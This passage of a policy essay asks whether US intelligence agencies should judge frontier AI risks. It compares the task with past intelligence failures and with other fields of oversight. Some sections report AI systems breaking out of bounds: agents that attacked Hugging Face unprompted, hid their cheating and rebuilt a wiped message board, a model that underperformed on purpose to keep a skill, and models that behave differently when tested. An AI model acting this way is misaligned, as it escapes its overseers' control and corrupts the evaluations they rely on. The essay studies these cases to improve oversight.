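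Britain's National Cyber Security Centre, part of the signals intelligence agency GCHQ, has published forecasts that are easier to check. In January 2024 it judged that AI would almost certainly increase the volume and impact of cyber attacks over the next two years. In May 2025 it judged that fully automated, end-to-end advanced attacks were unlikely before 2027. Fourteen months later, OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face without a human directing them. Whether that refutes the second forecast depends partly on what counts as "advanced". On the British probability scale, "unlikely" means 25 to 35 per cent, so one such attack would not show that the forecast was badly calibrated. The American scale uses the same word for 20 to 45 per cent, so a reader used to that scale might have prepared differently.

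Most National Intelligence Estimates are secret, so the public cannot know whether the agencies have written one on frontier AI. Congress requires the annual threat assessment but lets the agencies decide how much to say about AI. It was more specific in the defence authorisation act for 2026, which required the Pentagon to set up a steering committee to study the path towards general AI, including what adversaries are doing.

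### What Executive Order 14409 asks of the NSA

On 2 June 2026 President Trump signed an order that gave a central role to the National Security Agency (NSA), which intercepts foreign communications and protects the government's most sensitive networks. Section 3 of the text, in Federal Register's *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026), describes a process with these steps:

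1. Agencies develop a classified benchmark for the cyber capabilities of AI models, and a threshold above which a model counts as a "covered frontier model".
2. A developer may ask the government whether a model under development passes the threshold.
3. If it does, the developer may give the government access for up to 30 days before releasing the model to "trusted partners", such as operators of critical infrastructure.
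4. The developer and the government choose those partners together.

The NSA's director makes the determination after consulting the National Cyber Director, the president's science adviser, the head of the cybersecurity agency CISA and others. The order is ambiguous about what the determination covers. Read literally, the order lets the director set the threshold. The Federation of American Scientists' *Towards Evidence-Based Frontier AI Safety* (2026) interprets the determination as also including the decision on each model, and criticises the order for letting one official both set and apply the standard.

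There is also a gap between the second and third steps. The order provides for access to covered models, but agencies need some access to find out whether a model is covered. A developer that never asks whether its model is covered therefore keeps it outside the process.

The order states that nothing in section 3 authorises compulsory licensing, preclearance or permits for new models. Agencies therefore cannot use the section as a legal basis for requiring a licence, but Congress could still require one. According to the Congressional Research Service, the administration has already required Anthropic to suspend access to a model with advanced cyber capabilities. A company that knows this may find it harder to refuse a voluntary test.

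The benchmark measures only cyber capabilities, so a model would not become "covered" because it could help someone make a biological weapon or because it regularly evaded its developer's monitoring. NIST, CAISI's parent institute, has only a consulting role in this part of the order.

Three days later Trump issued National Security Presidential Memorandum 11 (NSPM-11), which treats the agencies as users of AI. According to the Congressional Research Service, it directs them to work with industry to make the most advanced models "broadly available to national security professionals". The models they adopt should be reliable and controllable. It also directs the DNI, the NSA and two government departments to help companies secure their data centres and AI technology. This help could include joint testing.

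By August the NSA was seeking access to "all" AI models, its deputy director said, which is more than the order provides for (DiMolfetta, 2026, *NSA wants access to ‘all’ AI models, top official says*). He did not say which companies had joined the voluntary programme, so outsiders could not tell how many models the agency could not access.

### The Super Intelligence Force

On 4 October 2026 Trump named Jay Clayton, the new director of national intelligence (DNI), to lead an AI task force called the Super Intelligence Force. Fortune's *Trump names national intelligence director Jay Clayton* (2026) lists three other members: Andrew Ferguson, who chairs the Federal Trade Commission; Emil Michael, the Pentagon's chief technology officer; and Scott Kupor, who runs the federal personnel office. The group answers to Trump and his chief of staff. Carter (2026) reported in *Trump announces 'Super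 Intelligence Force' led by DNI Jay Clayton* that Vice President JD Vance and Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent are also members.

The task force adopted its charter on 15 October, which started a 120-day period for settling how the government should handle AI. That period ends on 12 February 2027. The task force also agreed to commission the president's science advisers to study AI risks. Stan lists the study's three subjects as cybersecurity and critical infrastructure, biosecurity and dual-use applications, and "model control and accountability", which makes it broader than the NSA's benchmark. Neither the study nor the task force's conclusions appear to have been available by early December 2026.

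Clayton's own work is mostly policy. He and the National Cyber Director, Sean Cairncross, run the working group on the voluntary accord that AI executives signed in September. Mint's *How to ensure that AI disruption doesn’t leave workers behind* adds that he is responsible for "plans for responding to SI-enabled threats". In *The national intelligence chief steering AI*, Gold (2026) writes that the task force is focusing on using current law to make companies behave responsibly.

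Part of that law is criminal law. Bracewell's *The Implications Of DOJ’s New Super Intelligence Task Force* (2026) explains that the Justice Department has formed an AI unit to coordinate investigations and recommend enforcement priorities, and that this unit is the department's main contact with Clayton's task force. Michael is building the task force's early warning system for breaches. If a company's lawyers think a warning could reach prosecutors, they may advise the company to say as little as possible. Aviation regulators have long dealt with this problem by limiting the punishment of people who report their own mistakes, and the task force could do the same.

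### CAISSI's decline

As the intelligence agencies gained authority, the civilian tester, CAISI, lost staff and visibility. The government dismissed its director in April 2026 after only days in the job. His successor resigned after a few months, and the head of NIST has since run CAISI as well. Two former officials told the Associated Press that the centre's staff had recently been asked to report informally to a White House office (PBS News, *AP sources*, 2026).

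CAISI receives $10 million a year, about one-eighth of the budget of UK AISI. In August members of Congress began asking why it had stopped publishing reports on AI systems. OpenAI, which CAISI tests, had asked for more money and support for the centre. A company may prefer a respected government tester to a patchwork of state rules, and a good result from such a tester reassures customers.

Critics of the reporting line fear that officials could change or soften findings to please the industry. Others think that a tester closer to the president might gain influence and money. Both could happen, and in either case an informal line is worse than a formal one because nobody outside can see which instructions pass along it.

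### What intelligence agencies could add

The best argument for giving intelligence agencies part of the work of assessing frontier AI is that they can collect secrets abroad. A civilian institute can test a Chinese model that anyone may download, but it has no lawful way to find out what an unreleased model can do or how many chips a secret data centre holds. The ability to collect secrets does not guarantee good judgement, as the surprise over DeepSeek showed.

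American intelligence analysts also have common standards for describing evidence and likelihood, whereas a developer can call a risk "low" in a system card without explaining what that means. But a civilian institute could adopt the same standards right away. The agencies adopted them only after the intelligence failure over Iraq, and they don't always apply them in public.

Since 2015, a directive has also required US intelligence agencies to warn the intended victim when they learn of a specific threat to kill, seriously injure or kidnap someone. This duty would not have covered a break-in at a statistics portal in Australia, which OpenAI reported to an address for security tips. But agencies are better equipped to pass on such a warning, because they have staff on duty at night, secure lines to allied governments and a daily briefing for the president.

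Finally, agencies know how to keep secrets, so developers might let cleared staff in secure rooms examine model parameters or training methods that they would never show to an ordinary contractor. The Congressional Research Service warns that collecting such details on government systems would attract attackers. The 2017 WannaCry attack, which disrupted hospitals across England, used a hacking tool stolen from the NSA.

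### Limits on spying at home

Most frontier developers are American, and US law sharply restricts what intelligence agencies may collect on American people and companies. The agencies could therefore know more about a laboratory in Hangzhou than about one in San Francisco. Estimates based on this uneven evidence might exaggerate foreign dangers and overlook domestic ones.

The restrictions do allow agencies to receive information that a company volunteers, and Executive Order 14409 relies on this. But agencies would then depend on developers' cooperation, and the same dependence limits UK AISI and CAISI.

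Cooperation between companies and intelligence agencies can also lead to abuse. From 1945 to 1975, American telegraph companies gave the NSA and its predecessors copies of international telegrams, including messages sent by Americans. They did so without a court order, and the public learned of it only when the Senate investigated. An AI developer holds records of what millions of people have typed into its models, so any agreement it makes with the NSA should state that access to a model does not include access to its users' conversations.

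### Secret benchmarks and the encryption warning

There are good reasons to keep a cyber benchmark secret. Developers who saw the questions could train models on them, and some questions might teach attackers a new method. But secrecy also keeps outsiders from finding mistakes in the benchmark.

The NSA's history with encryption supports both points. In the 1970s it helped shape the Data Encryption Standard and kept the reasons for some design choices secret. Outsiders suspected a hidden weakness, but academics who discovered a new kind of attack around 1990 found that those choices protected against it. In 2006 NIST approved a random-number generator that had come from the NSA. The next year, two researchers showed that whoever chose its constants could have built in a back door. NIST withdrew the generator in 2014, after leaked documents strengthened the suspicion. The researchers could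 find the possible back door only because NIST had published the design, and nobody without a clearance can examine the classified benchmark that way.

An official statement is hard to judge without the evidence behind it, as a recent warning shows. On 2 December 2026 the NSA, CISA and the Office of the National Cyber Director announced that AI companies had disclosed discoveries affecting some encryption systems in use, and said that these did "not present an immediate and widespread threat". The same day, the NSA urged operators of classified and military networks to "immediately accelerate" their move to stronger encryption (Matishak and Martin 2026, *Feds*). CBS News' *NSA urges agencies to strengthen defenses* reports that the NSA called the discoveries, together with progress in quantum computing, a "significant threat".

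The statements are compatible. A threat that is not "immediate and widespread" could be immediate for a few systems, or widespread but years away. In those phrases, the agencies did not say which they meant, and they gave no probability. In *Cybersecurity experts urge calm as government encryption warnings spark confusion*, Geller (2026) reports that experts saw no evidence that AI had cracked modern encryption, but still advised businesses to adopt new algorithms quickly. Outside experts could correct the public's impression because they know a lot about encryption in general. They could say much less about a model that only the NSA had tested.

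The next day, Clayton's task force met the companies that had signed the accord. CNA's *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday* (2026) reports that, according to the White House, both sides "reiterated the government's assessment" of the discoveries. AI companies had supplied the evidence, so their agreement added little. One of the three offices behind the original statement also makes policy, so estimators, policymakers and suppliers of evidence were all endorsing the same sentence.

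The NSA could reduce the problem without revealing its benchmark questions. It could publish how often the benchmark gives different results on a second run, how many models it has tested, and how many passed the threshold. The order already lets agencies share assessments with developers and researchers "as appropriate". In April, UK AISI published its result for Claude Mythos Preview in far more detail than these figures would give.

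### A contest between states

Intelligence agencies exist mainly to watch foreign governments, so they may treat AI as a race with China even when the danger comes from an American company's mistake. The threat assessment tended to frame AI this way, and the task force's stated purpose, to ensure that America "continues to lead the World in Super Intelligence", does so more strongly. An analyst who thinks mainly about the race will ask whether a safety measure slows the United States down, but may forget to ask whether an unsafe model would harm the country.

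US intelligence agencies tend to focus on foreign adversaries, but they can also assess dangers that have no enemy behind them. They published National Intelligence Estimates on infectious diseases in 2000 and climate change in 2021, and their annual assessments warned of a pandemic before Covid-19. The race with China also matters to anyone who wants limits on AI, because governments will want to know whether a rival is keeping to those limits. The agencies' focus on adversaries is therefore a reason to specify the question when requesting an estimate. "What could go wrong with American models in the next year?" would be harder to turn into a report on China than "What threats does AI pose?"

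### Expertise and the interests of a user

People who understand how companies train frontier models are scarce, and the companies can pay them many times a government salary. The executive order directs the federal personnel office to expand hiring of cybersecurity specialists, but it does not mention biologists or people who study how models behave in training. The NSA has many mathematicians and experts in breaking into computers, so it is better equipped to test cyber capabilities than almost any civilian body, but it has no comparable advantage in biology. Even when the government has the right experts, other agencies can outvote them, as they did the Department of Energy's centrifuge specialists over Iraq's aluminium tubes.

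The agencies' own use of AI gives them conflicting interests. The government asks to see "covered" models early, so an agency that wants access to all models has a reason to set the threshold for coverage low, which would tend to produce false alarms. Officers who already rely on a model have the opposite incentive, because they could lose it if it is found unsafe. The NSA may also value the ability to break into networks, which its benchmark treats as dangerous.

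These interests are mixed, and the NSA would suffer badly if an unsafe model got into the networks it protects. Daily users also notice faults that a 30-day test misses. The sensible precaution is to keep the testers separate from the people who buy and use the models. The task force does not do this at its highest level, where the man building the incident-reporting system is also the Pentagon's chief technology officer.

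### Kent's rule and Clayton's two jobs

Sherman Kent argued in *Strategic Intelligence for American World Policy* (1949) that analysts need to be close enough to know what decisions policymakers face, but not so close that they start to favour a policy and lose their objectivity. He thought being too far away was the greater danger.

As DNI, Clayton leads the agencies that would write an estimate of AI risk, and the law requires their intelligence to be independent of political considerations. He also heads the task force, so he helps run the policy that such an estimate would judge. If analysts concluded that companies' controls were failing despite the accord, they would have to tell Clayton that his own working group was not succeeding. Even without an order from him, analysts who know what he has defended in public may soften the wording.

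Even if Clayton is scrupulously honest, readers have reason to trust his reassurances less. Suppose a danger is 30 per cent likely. An official with no stake in the policy would issue a reassuring report in 90 per cent of cases without the danger and in 20 per cent of cases with it. After such a report, the probability of danger is:

(0.3 × 0.2) / (0.3 × 0.2 + 0.7 × 0.9) ≈ 9 per cent

If a stake in the policy raises the second figure from 20 to 60 per cent, the same report lowers the probability only to about 22 per cent. These numbers are invented, but readers do face this problem, because nobody can tell from the report whether the official who wrote it had a stake in the policy.

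In the 1980s, President Reagan's CIA director, William Casey, sat in the cabinet and promoted his own policies. Secretary of State George Shultz told Congress in 1987 that he had come to doubt the objectivity of some of the intelligence he received, and he wanted intelligence kept separate from policymaking. Yet John McCone, President Kennedy's CIA director, also took part in policy discussions, and he was right about the missiles in Cuba when the analysts were wrong.

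There is also a serious argument for combining the jobs, since Clayton can act on the warnings he receives. He can hear a warning from his analysts in the morning and raise it with the president's chief of staff that afternoon, while an official responsible only for estimates might wait weeks for a meeting.

That benefit requires Clayton to receive the warning but not to approve its text. He could keep the task force and hand final approval of AI estimates to an official outside it. Agencies that disagree could send their dissents to the congressional intelligence committees at the same time as the main text. These changes would make altered wording harder to hide, but some pressure would remain because nearly every official who could take over final approval owes the job to the same president.

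### Four other arrangements

Britain put its testing institute, UK AISI, in the science and technology department and gave intelligence officials a supporting role. The director of GCHQ sat on the advisory board of the institute's predecessor. Under this arrangement, the institute published results that other researchers could criticise. But CAISI, the American version, lost its leaders and its voice within a year. A civilian institute needs secure funding and a director whom ministers cannot easily dismiss, or it may end up less independent than an intelligence agency.

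The Federation of American Scientists proposes keeping Executive Order 14409 and adding outside assessors from federally funded research and development centres. These are non-profit organisations that work mainly for the government, such as MIT's Lincoln Laboratory and the Institute for Defense Analyses. They already have secure buildings and staff with security clearances, and their contracts restrict outside work, so they do not depend on the developers' money. Agencies would still make the final decision. The Federation also asks NIST to publish criteria for choosing trusted partners, which the order left undefined.

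The centres would be independent of the companies but not of the Pentagon, which would select them and already pays them. RAND was in a similar position during the missile gap, when it took its figures from the Air Force. If the NSA's staff catch 70 of 100 errors in a benchmark, an outside assessor who finds 60 per cent of the remaining 30 leaves 12. An assessor who shares the NSA's assumptions and finds only 20 per cent leaves 24. An outside assessment also takes time, which matters when the whole review lasts 30 days.

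Congress could instead create an independent body by statute. The National Transportation Safety Board is a good model because it investigates accidents but leaves the rules to other agencies, which separates findings from policy much as Kent wanted. Its five members serve fixed terms, and no more than three may belong to one party. Congress could give a similar body for AI the power to demand records from developers. But Trump dismissed the board's vice-chair in May 2025, long before his term ended, so a fixed term offers less protection than it seems to.

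| Arrangement | Evidence it could obtain | Who could check its work | Main threat to its independence |
|---|---|---|---|
| NSA and DNI | Foreign secrets, and American models by consent | Mostly cleared officials | Policy roles and their own use of AI |
| Civilian institute | Models by consent | Anyone, if it publishes | Ministers' control of budget and staff |
| Research centres | Models that agencies pass on | Agencies, and others if they allow it | Reliance on the Pentagon |
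| Statutory body | Whatever Congress lets it demand | Congress, courts and the public | Dismissals and budget cuts |

The remaining option is to divide the work by subject. The United States tried this in October 2024, when President Biden made CAISI's predecessor the main contact for developers. He assigned classified testing of cyber capabilities to the NSA and of nuclear risks to the Department of Energy. Such a division gives each question to the agency with the relevant expertise. It also lets the civilian institute publish its findings on biology and on agents that escape control, while the NSA keeps its attack methods secret.

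This seems the best of the arrangements, but it could scatter the evidence, as happened before Pearl Harbor. The procedure for National Intelligence Estimates is a reasonable way to combine the findings if CAISI takes part as an equal, with the right to record a dissent. The State Department's intelligence bureau used that right over Iraq, but it had its own analysts and a secretary of state to protect it, whereas CAISI has a small budget and no permanent director.

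## Where the comparison with intelligence failure breaks down

Whichever institution assesses frontier AI, the intelligence agencies' old mistakes are a useful guide only if its work resembles theirs closely enough. The argument from analogy runs as follows:

1. Intelligence agencies repeatedly made certain errors, such as depending on a single source or assuming that an adversary thought as they did.
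2. Identifiable conditions caused those errors.
3. People who assess AI work under the same conditions.
4. They will therefore tend to make the same errors, and remedies that suit the agencies will suit them too.

The errors in intelligence work are well documented, but the rest of the argument is less secure. AI assessors work under conditions that differ in several ways from those of intelligence analysts, inquiries into failures are poor at establishing causes, and other professions may have better remedies.

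### Puzzles and mysteries

In *Intelligence for an Age of Terror*, Gregory Treverton, a former vice chairman of the National Intelligence Council, distinguishes puzzles from mysteries. A puzzle has an answer that analysts could find with the right information, such as how many warheads a Soviet missile carried. A mystery has no such answer, usually because the outcome depends on what people have yet to do.

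Fishbein and Treverton (2004), in *Making Sense of Transnational Threats*, add a category called "complexities" for situations in which many small actors react to circumstances and to one another. They think these situations have too many possible outcomes for analysts to give useful probabilities, and that analysts should therefore keep watching for new patterns. Typical questions about AI fall into all three categories.

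| Question | Category | What could answer it |
|---|---|---|
| What can this model do now? | Mostly a puzzle | Tests, given enough time and access |
| What is its developer training? | Puzzle | The developer's records |
| What will the next generation of models do? | Mystery | Nothing yet, though trends suggest probabilities |
| What will a thousand agents do together? | Complexity | Watching them as they work |

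More access and testing bring assessors closer to knowing what a model can do now. This is still not a pure puzzle, because users may later find better ways to instruct the model or give it better tools. Access and testing help much less with the next generation. An evaluator with an employee's access could learn how much computing power the developer plans to use and how early training runs have gone, but even the developer does not know what the finished model will do. Lessons about source dependence therefore matter most for puzzles, where better evidence exists but the assessor lacks it, while continuity bias is the greater danger with mysteries.

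Treverton's *Risks and Riddles*, in Smithsonian magazine, argues that US agencies went wrong over Iraq by treating its weapons as a puzzle and concentrating on technical details. Had the agencies treated the weapons as a mystery, they might have asked whether Saddam Hussein feared his local enemies more than the United States and was boasting of weapons he did not have. But whether the weapons existed was a puzzle by Treverton's own definition, and investigators solved it after the invasion. His example better supports the idea that analysts who can't get a missing fact should also consider motives. An assessor who can't find out whether a company is training a much larger model can still ask why the company would want people to believe it is.

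### Harm that nobody intends

Most famous intelligence failures involved an enemy with a plan, but AI could do great harm without any plan for intelligence agencies to discover. Bailey gives the example of social media, which promised to connect people and in some cases divided them, although the technology had no intent to harm. Langan Riekhof and Lin mention asbestos, which had many industrial uses before anyone knew that it caused cancer.

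This difference weakens the lessons about deception and about seeing the world as an adversary sees it, as well as the method of indicators and warning. Grabo could list the steps towards an invasion because any army has to supply its troops and order them forward. An accident may need no preparation, so assessors have to look for weak safeguards and for people or systems that a failure could harm.

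Whether anyone intends the harm matters more to the comparison than whether a state is involved. People sometimes describe the difference as one between states and non-state groups, because intelligence agencies developed while monitoring the Soviet Union and companies build frontier AI. But al-Qaeda was a non-state group too. According to Treverton, the hijackers of 11 September chose their method because airliners full of fuel were vulnerable, passenger checks were weak, and they would not have to obtain explosives. Analysts who asked how al-Qaeda might attack had a chance of working out that method.

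| | Someone intends the harm | Nobody intends it |
|---|---|---|
| State | Soviet missiles in Cuba | The Chernobyl nuclear accident |
| Non-state group | 11 September | An AI developer's faulty safeguards |

Analysts' work changes when the target is a non-state group rather than a state. States have borders, hierarchies and established habits, whereas terrorist groups vary widely and adapt to their target's defences. Fishbein and Treverton warn that a prediction about such a group may turn out wrong because the defences it prompts lead the group to change its plan. Criminals who use AI will probably behave in the same way, and the lessons of 11 September apply to them almost unchanged.

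The Hugging Face attack fits the table badly. No person intended it, so it resembles an accident, but the agents chose their target and gave reasons for breaking in.

### Whether a model can be an adversary

A model that concealed its abilities or aims would be an adversary to its assessors, which AI assessment otherwise seems to lack. Like the targets of intelligence agencies, it would gain from its assessors' mistakes, so the agencies' experience with deception would become directly relevant.

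There is some evidence of concealment, such as the Hugging Face agents' attempts to hide their cheating. *Who Can Say No?* (Rosenbacke, Rosenbacke et al., 2026) adds details from a September 2026 report by the UN's scientific panel on AI. OpenAI wiped the agents' message board and rebuilt the service they had used for it, but when testing restarted, the agents built a new board within days. Engineers had noticed some unauthorised traffic in May but did not understand what it meant until an audit in July.

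Models can also hide an ability. In December 2024 Apollo Research reported that Claude 3.5 Sonnet had deliberately done badly on arithmetic questions after reading that a high score would lead its developer to remove the skill. The researchers had set up the situation to see whether this would happen, so the result is weak evidence of how often it happens elsewhere.

Current models can therefore conceal particular actions, and at least one has held back an ability when it had a reason to. None of this shows that a model has a lasting aim of its own that it hides from one task to the next. The agents at OpenAI were trying to get past a scorer, and the outside investigators found that they rarely seemed motivated to deceive people. Evaluation awareness makes reassuring results harder to trust, but a model may behave differently in a test without any long-term plan.

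Finding no evidence of a hidden aim is only mildly reassuring, since a model that hid one well would leave little evidence. But an assessor who concludes from this alone that a model is hiding something repeats the Air Force's mistake of treating photographs that showed no missiles as proof that the missiles were well hidden. Assessors who suspect concealment need a test that could count against their suspicion. For example, if they think a model is deliberately failing at a task, they can train a copy of it on a few correct examples. A sudden large improvement would suggest the model already had the ability, and repeated failure would be evidence that it did not.

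Even a deceptive model would be easier to study than Khrushchev, because testers can copy it, observe it in staged situations and examine its internal workings. But that advantage may shrink. Rosenbacke and colleagues cite the UN panel's warning that today's safeguards may not hold once AI systems can understand and plan around them.

### Evidence that assessors can demand, repeat or look up

The CIA could not order Moscow to open its missile factories or Germany to hand over Curveball, but a government can legally require companies in its own country to admit inspectors. *Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI* (Charnock, Williams and colleagues, 2026) lists nuclear power, banking and meat production among the industries where inspectors already work on site. The power to require access weakens the lesson that assessors have to manage with whatever a supplier gives them. Even hostile states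 can agree to inspections, as the United States and the Soviet Union did for some of their missile sites in 1987.

But OpenAI is a domestic company only in the United States. It was a foreign company to the Australian officials investigating the Medicare breach, and the US government cannot compel DeepSeek. The US government also buys AI from the companies it could compel, which gives it a commercial reason to be lenient with them that the CIA did not have when assessing Soviet missile factories.

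Testers can also repeat their observations, which gives them better evidence than the analysts of 1962 had when they tried to predict a single decision by Khrushchev. If a model misbehaves with probability p in each independent run, the chance of seeing no misbehaviour in n runs is (1 − p)^n. Setting this equal to 5 per cent gives p of roughly 3/n when n is large. After 1,000 runs without misbehaviour, testers can be 95 per cent confident that the rate is below about 0.3 per cent, provided that the model behaves the same way in use. But if people use the model a million times a day, a rate of 0.3 per cent would still mean 3,000 failures daily.

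Those 1,000 runs also give evidence only about the version tested. *Supervising what you cannot inspect* (Juneja and Sane, 2026) compares AI with the scorecards banks have long used in their decisions. A scorecard was a short list of weighted factors that stayed the same over time, and a supervisor could trace each factor to the bank's documents. Banks now rent AI models that change continually. Repeated testing reduces the need to guess at a model's intentions, but testers have to start again when the model changes.

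Much of the evidence about AI is public, so lessons about secrecy apply less to it. Langan Riekhof and Lin blame the shock over DeepSeek's R1 on a lack of regular contact between officials and AI researchers. Few of the researchers were surprised. Specialists had known for decades how to tailor software to weaker chips, as DeepSeek did, but had used the technique less as chips became cheaper and more powerful.

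When the evidence is available, the difficulty is noticing what matters. Treverton describes the same problem before 11 September, when two of the hijackers lived in San Diego under their own names and California's motor-vehicle records held their real addresses. But much of the evidence about AI agents inside companies remains private, and the lessons about dependence on suppliers still apply to that evidence.

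### How quickly estimates age

Many AI forecasts can be checked within months, so assessors can learn from their mistakes sooner than intelligence analysts usually could. Suppose a forecaster claims to be right 80 per cent of the time but is right only 60 per cent of the time. About 30 independent forecasts would give a good chance of detecting this. An agency that answers one comparable question a year would need 30 years to make that many, while someone who makes ten forecasts every three months would need nine months. The lesson that assessors rarely discover how overconfident they are therefore applies less to forecasts of benchmark scores and release dates, though it still applies to forecasts of catastrophes.

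AI estimates also go out of date sooner. If the length of task that models can complete doubles every four months, it grows by a factor of about 2.8 in the six months that agencies spend drafting a National Intelligence Estimate. Amodei, in *Policy on the AI Exponential*, compares political institutions with Treebeard, Tolkien's talking tree, who takes a day to say hello to another tree. The comparison is apt, although Amodei's own company contributes to the pace of AI development that governments cannot match.

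This weakens the case for copying the agencies' slow, line-by-line coordination, although rushed estimates can also go wrong, as the 2002 estimate on Iraq did. Fishbein and Treverton preferred to have analysts review their assumptions continually, as do aircraft carrier crews and nuclear power plant staff, who treat even a small failure as a sign that something may be wrong with the whole system. Fishbein and Treverton admitted that nobody could be confident this approach would improve warning, but it does at least avoid estimates that describe outdated AI models.

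Finally, an assessment can change what it describes. Tests of Claude Mythos Preview led Anthropic to withhold the model from the public in April 2026 and give it to a small group of vetted companies for defensive work. Notice & Comment's *A Procedural Framework for Frontier-AI Cyber Risk Convenings* adds that the Treasury secretary and the chair of the Federal Reserve then privately briefed the heads of five major banks. Treverton thought Cold War analysts could usually assume that the Soviet Union would do much the same whatever the United States did, but an AI assessor can't assume this about a developer that reads the assessment.

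A report that prompts good precautions may later look alarmist, just as a warning may look wrong after it makes an attacker call off an attack. This makes it harder to learn from past false alarms. An assessor could instead forecast what would happen if the developer released the model without new safeguards, but if the developer then adds them, nobody can score that forecast either.

### Lessons drawn only from failures

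The comparison so far depends on historians knowing what caused the agencies' errors. Jervis's warning about studying only failures is a reason to doubt that they do. An invented example shows how badly such a study can mislead.

An inquiry that looks only at failed estimates can't show whether a lack of outside challenge made failure more likely. Suppose it examines 20 failures and finds that no outsider had challenged 16 of them. If the agency also wrote 80 successful estimates, and 64 of those went unchallenged, the failure rate was 20 per cent both without a challenge (16 of 80) and with one (4 of 20). If only 32 of the successful estimates went unchallenged, the failure rates were 33 per cent without a challenge (16 of 48) and 8 per cent with one (4 of 52). The inquiry would report the same 16 out of 20 in both cases.

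Even if assessments that faced outside challenges failed clearly less often, that would not prove that the challenges prevent failure. Agencies may skip them when they are in a hurry, and the haste itself may cause the errors.

Successes are also hard to identify. Treverton points out that if no terrorist attack happens, prevention may have worked, the country may have been lucky, or the threat may never have been large. Some estimates count as both successes and failures. The 1962 estimate on Cuba wrongly judged missiles unlikely, but, as Gomez notes, it also advised the government to keep watching for them, and American intelligence later found them.

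Gomez thinks critics sometimes blame analysts for events that nobody could have foreseen. On 9 November 1989, an East German official made ambiguous remarks about new border rules at an impromptu press conference. Crowds went to the Berlin Wall, and within hours guards were letting them through. An inquiry into American analysts' work before that evening would probably have found untested assumptions and poor coordination, because most large organisations have both. It might then have blamed the analysts for a surprise that even the best analysis could not have prevented.

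The selection problem weakens some lessons more than others. The claim about mobile laboratories can be traced to Curveball's interviews, so the harm from depending on him is clear without a comparison group. It is much harder to show that a lack of imagination causes surprise attacks, because nobody has counted the agencies that lacked imagination and suffered no attack.

Fishbein and Treverton recommended regular reviews of successes as well as failures. AI assessors are well placed to do this. They could take every claim about dangerous capabilities from one year's system cards and check which held up, without knowing in advance which had failed.

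### Accident investigation, bank supervision and disease surveillance

Other professions also judge dangers they cannot fully see. According to *The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research* (2025), researchers who borrow from the regulation of nuclear power, aviation and similar industries are quite optimistic about adapting proven frameworks to AI. *Beyond Training* (2026) is more cautious and finds no complete template in any of these industries. Three such professions differ from intelligence in the evidence they use and in what they can do about a danger.

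| Approach | Main evidence | Can it work before the first disaster? | Power to stop the activity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Intelligence estimate | Secrets, public sources and judgement | Yes | None |
| Accident investigation | Wreckage, recordings and reports | Only by studying near misses | Usually left to a regulator |
| Bank supervision | Inspection of records and interviews | Yes | Strong |
| Disease surveillance | Counts of cases | Only after some people fall ill | Varies by country |

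Accident investigators can learn from events that involve no adversary, including those too small to make the news. In the United States, pilots and air traffic controllers can report incidents and near misses without fear of discipline, except in cases of gross negligence. *Bubble, Bubble, AI's Rumble* (2025) credits this scheme with contributing to a 95 per cent fall in commercial aviation deaths over two decades. It is unclear how much the scheme contributed, because aircraft and training also improved. *Beyond Training* recommends that AI regulators likewise separate reporting from liability.

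To reconstruct what an AI agent did, investigators need its activity logs, information about the tools it used, and access to the system itself, according to *Incident Analysis for AI Agents* (2025). But outside investigators of the Hugging Face attack could not question the model involved or directly access data from the relevant infrastructure, Charnock and colleagues report.

Accident investigation is less suitable for a technology that changes quickly. Airlines may fly the same type of aircraft for decades, so fixing a fault found after one crash can make thousands of later flights safer, but an AI developer may have replaced its model before the investigators finish. *The AI Evaluation Ecosystem* (2026) adds that people disagree more about what an AI test should measure than about a standard of airworthiness. Investigation also begins only after an accident, and nobody should wait for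 one that could kill millions.

Bank supervisors try to act before a disaster. Columbia SIPA's *Supervision Matters* (2026) presents research in which supervisors typically identified troubled banks before they failed, and examiners who visited in person learned things that were not in public data. Stricter supervision led to earlier, less costly closures of failing banks, but it also reduced lending. Strict supervision of AI would have a similar drawback, because people would wait longer for useful models.

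AI has only small-scale versions of such examinations. A bank examination can take up to a dozen people six to twelve weeks. In March 2026, one METR employee spent three weeks testing part of the system that monitors Anthropic's internal agents. Charnock and colleagues call this the first embedded assessment of a frontier developer's internal systems, and they want such assessments to run continuously, with public reports at least every quarter. Rosenbacke and colleagues object that outsiders at most AI companies can warn or publish but cannot stop anything. They point out that bank supervision, too, began as a voluntary arrangement and became binding only later.

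Supervisors who have the power to intervene do not always use it in time. When Silicon Valley Bank failed in March 2023, it had 31 unresolved warnings from its supervisors, according to the Federal Reserve's own review. Bank supervisors also know that they are trying to prevent losses that exceed a bank's capital. AI assessors have no comparable measure of how close a developer is to losing control of its agents.

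Disease surveillance is best at finding a pattern in many small events. Doctors and laboratories report cases that meet a shared definition, and epidemiologists compare the number of cases with the number they normally expect. If developers normally reported four escapes by AI agents a month, chance alone would produce twelve or more in only about one month in a thousand. But if developers were running three times as many agents, twelve would be the expected number. The method also relies on honest reporting, and a doctor who reports a patient's measles has much less to lose than a company that reports an escape by its own agent.

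Epidemiologists and aviation specialists also forecast incidents. *Open Problems in AI Incident Governance* (2026) suggests that AI researchers could do the same. This kind of forecasting identifies common types of incident and predicts how many more will occur, but it cannot do so for a type that has never happened. None of these three professions would find out whether a foreign government was training AI systems in secret, or which ones, so that question would still need an intelligence estimate.
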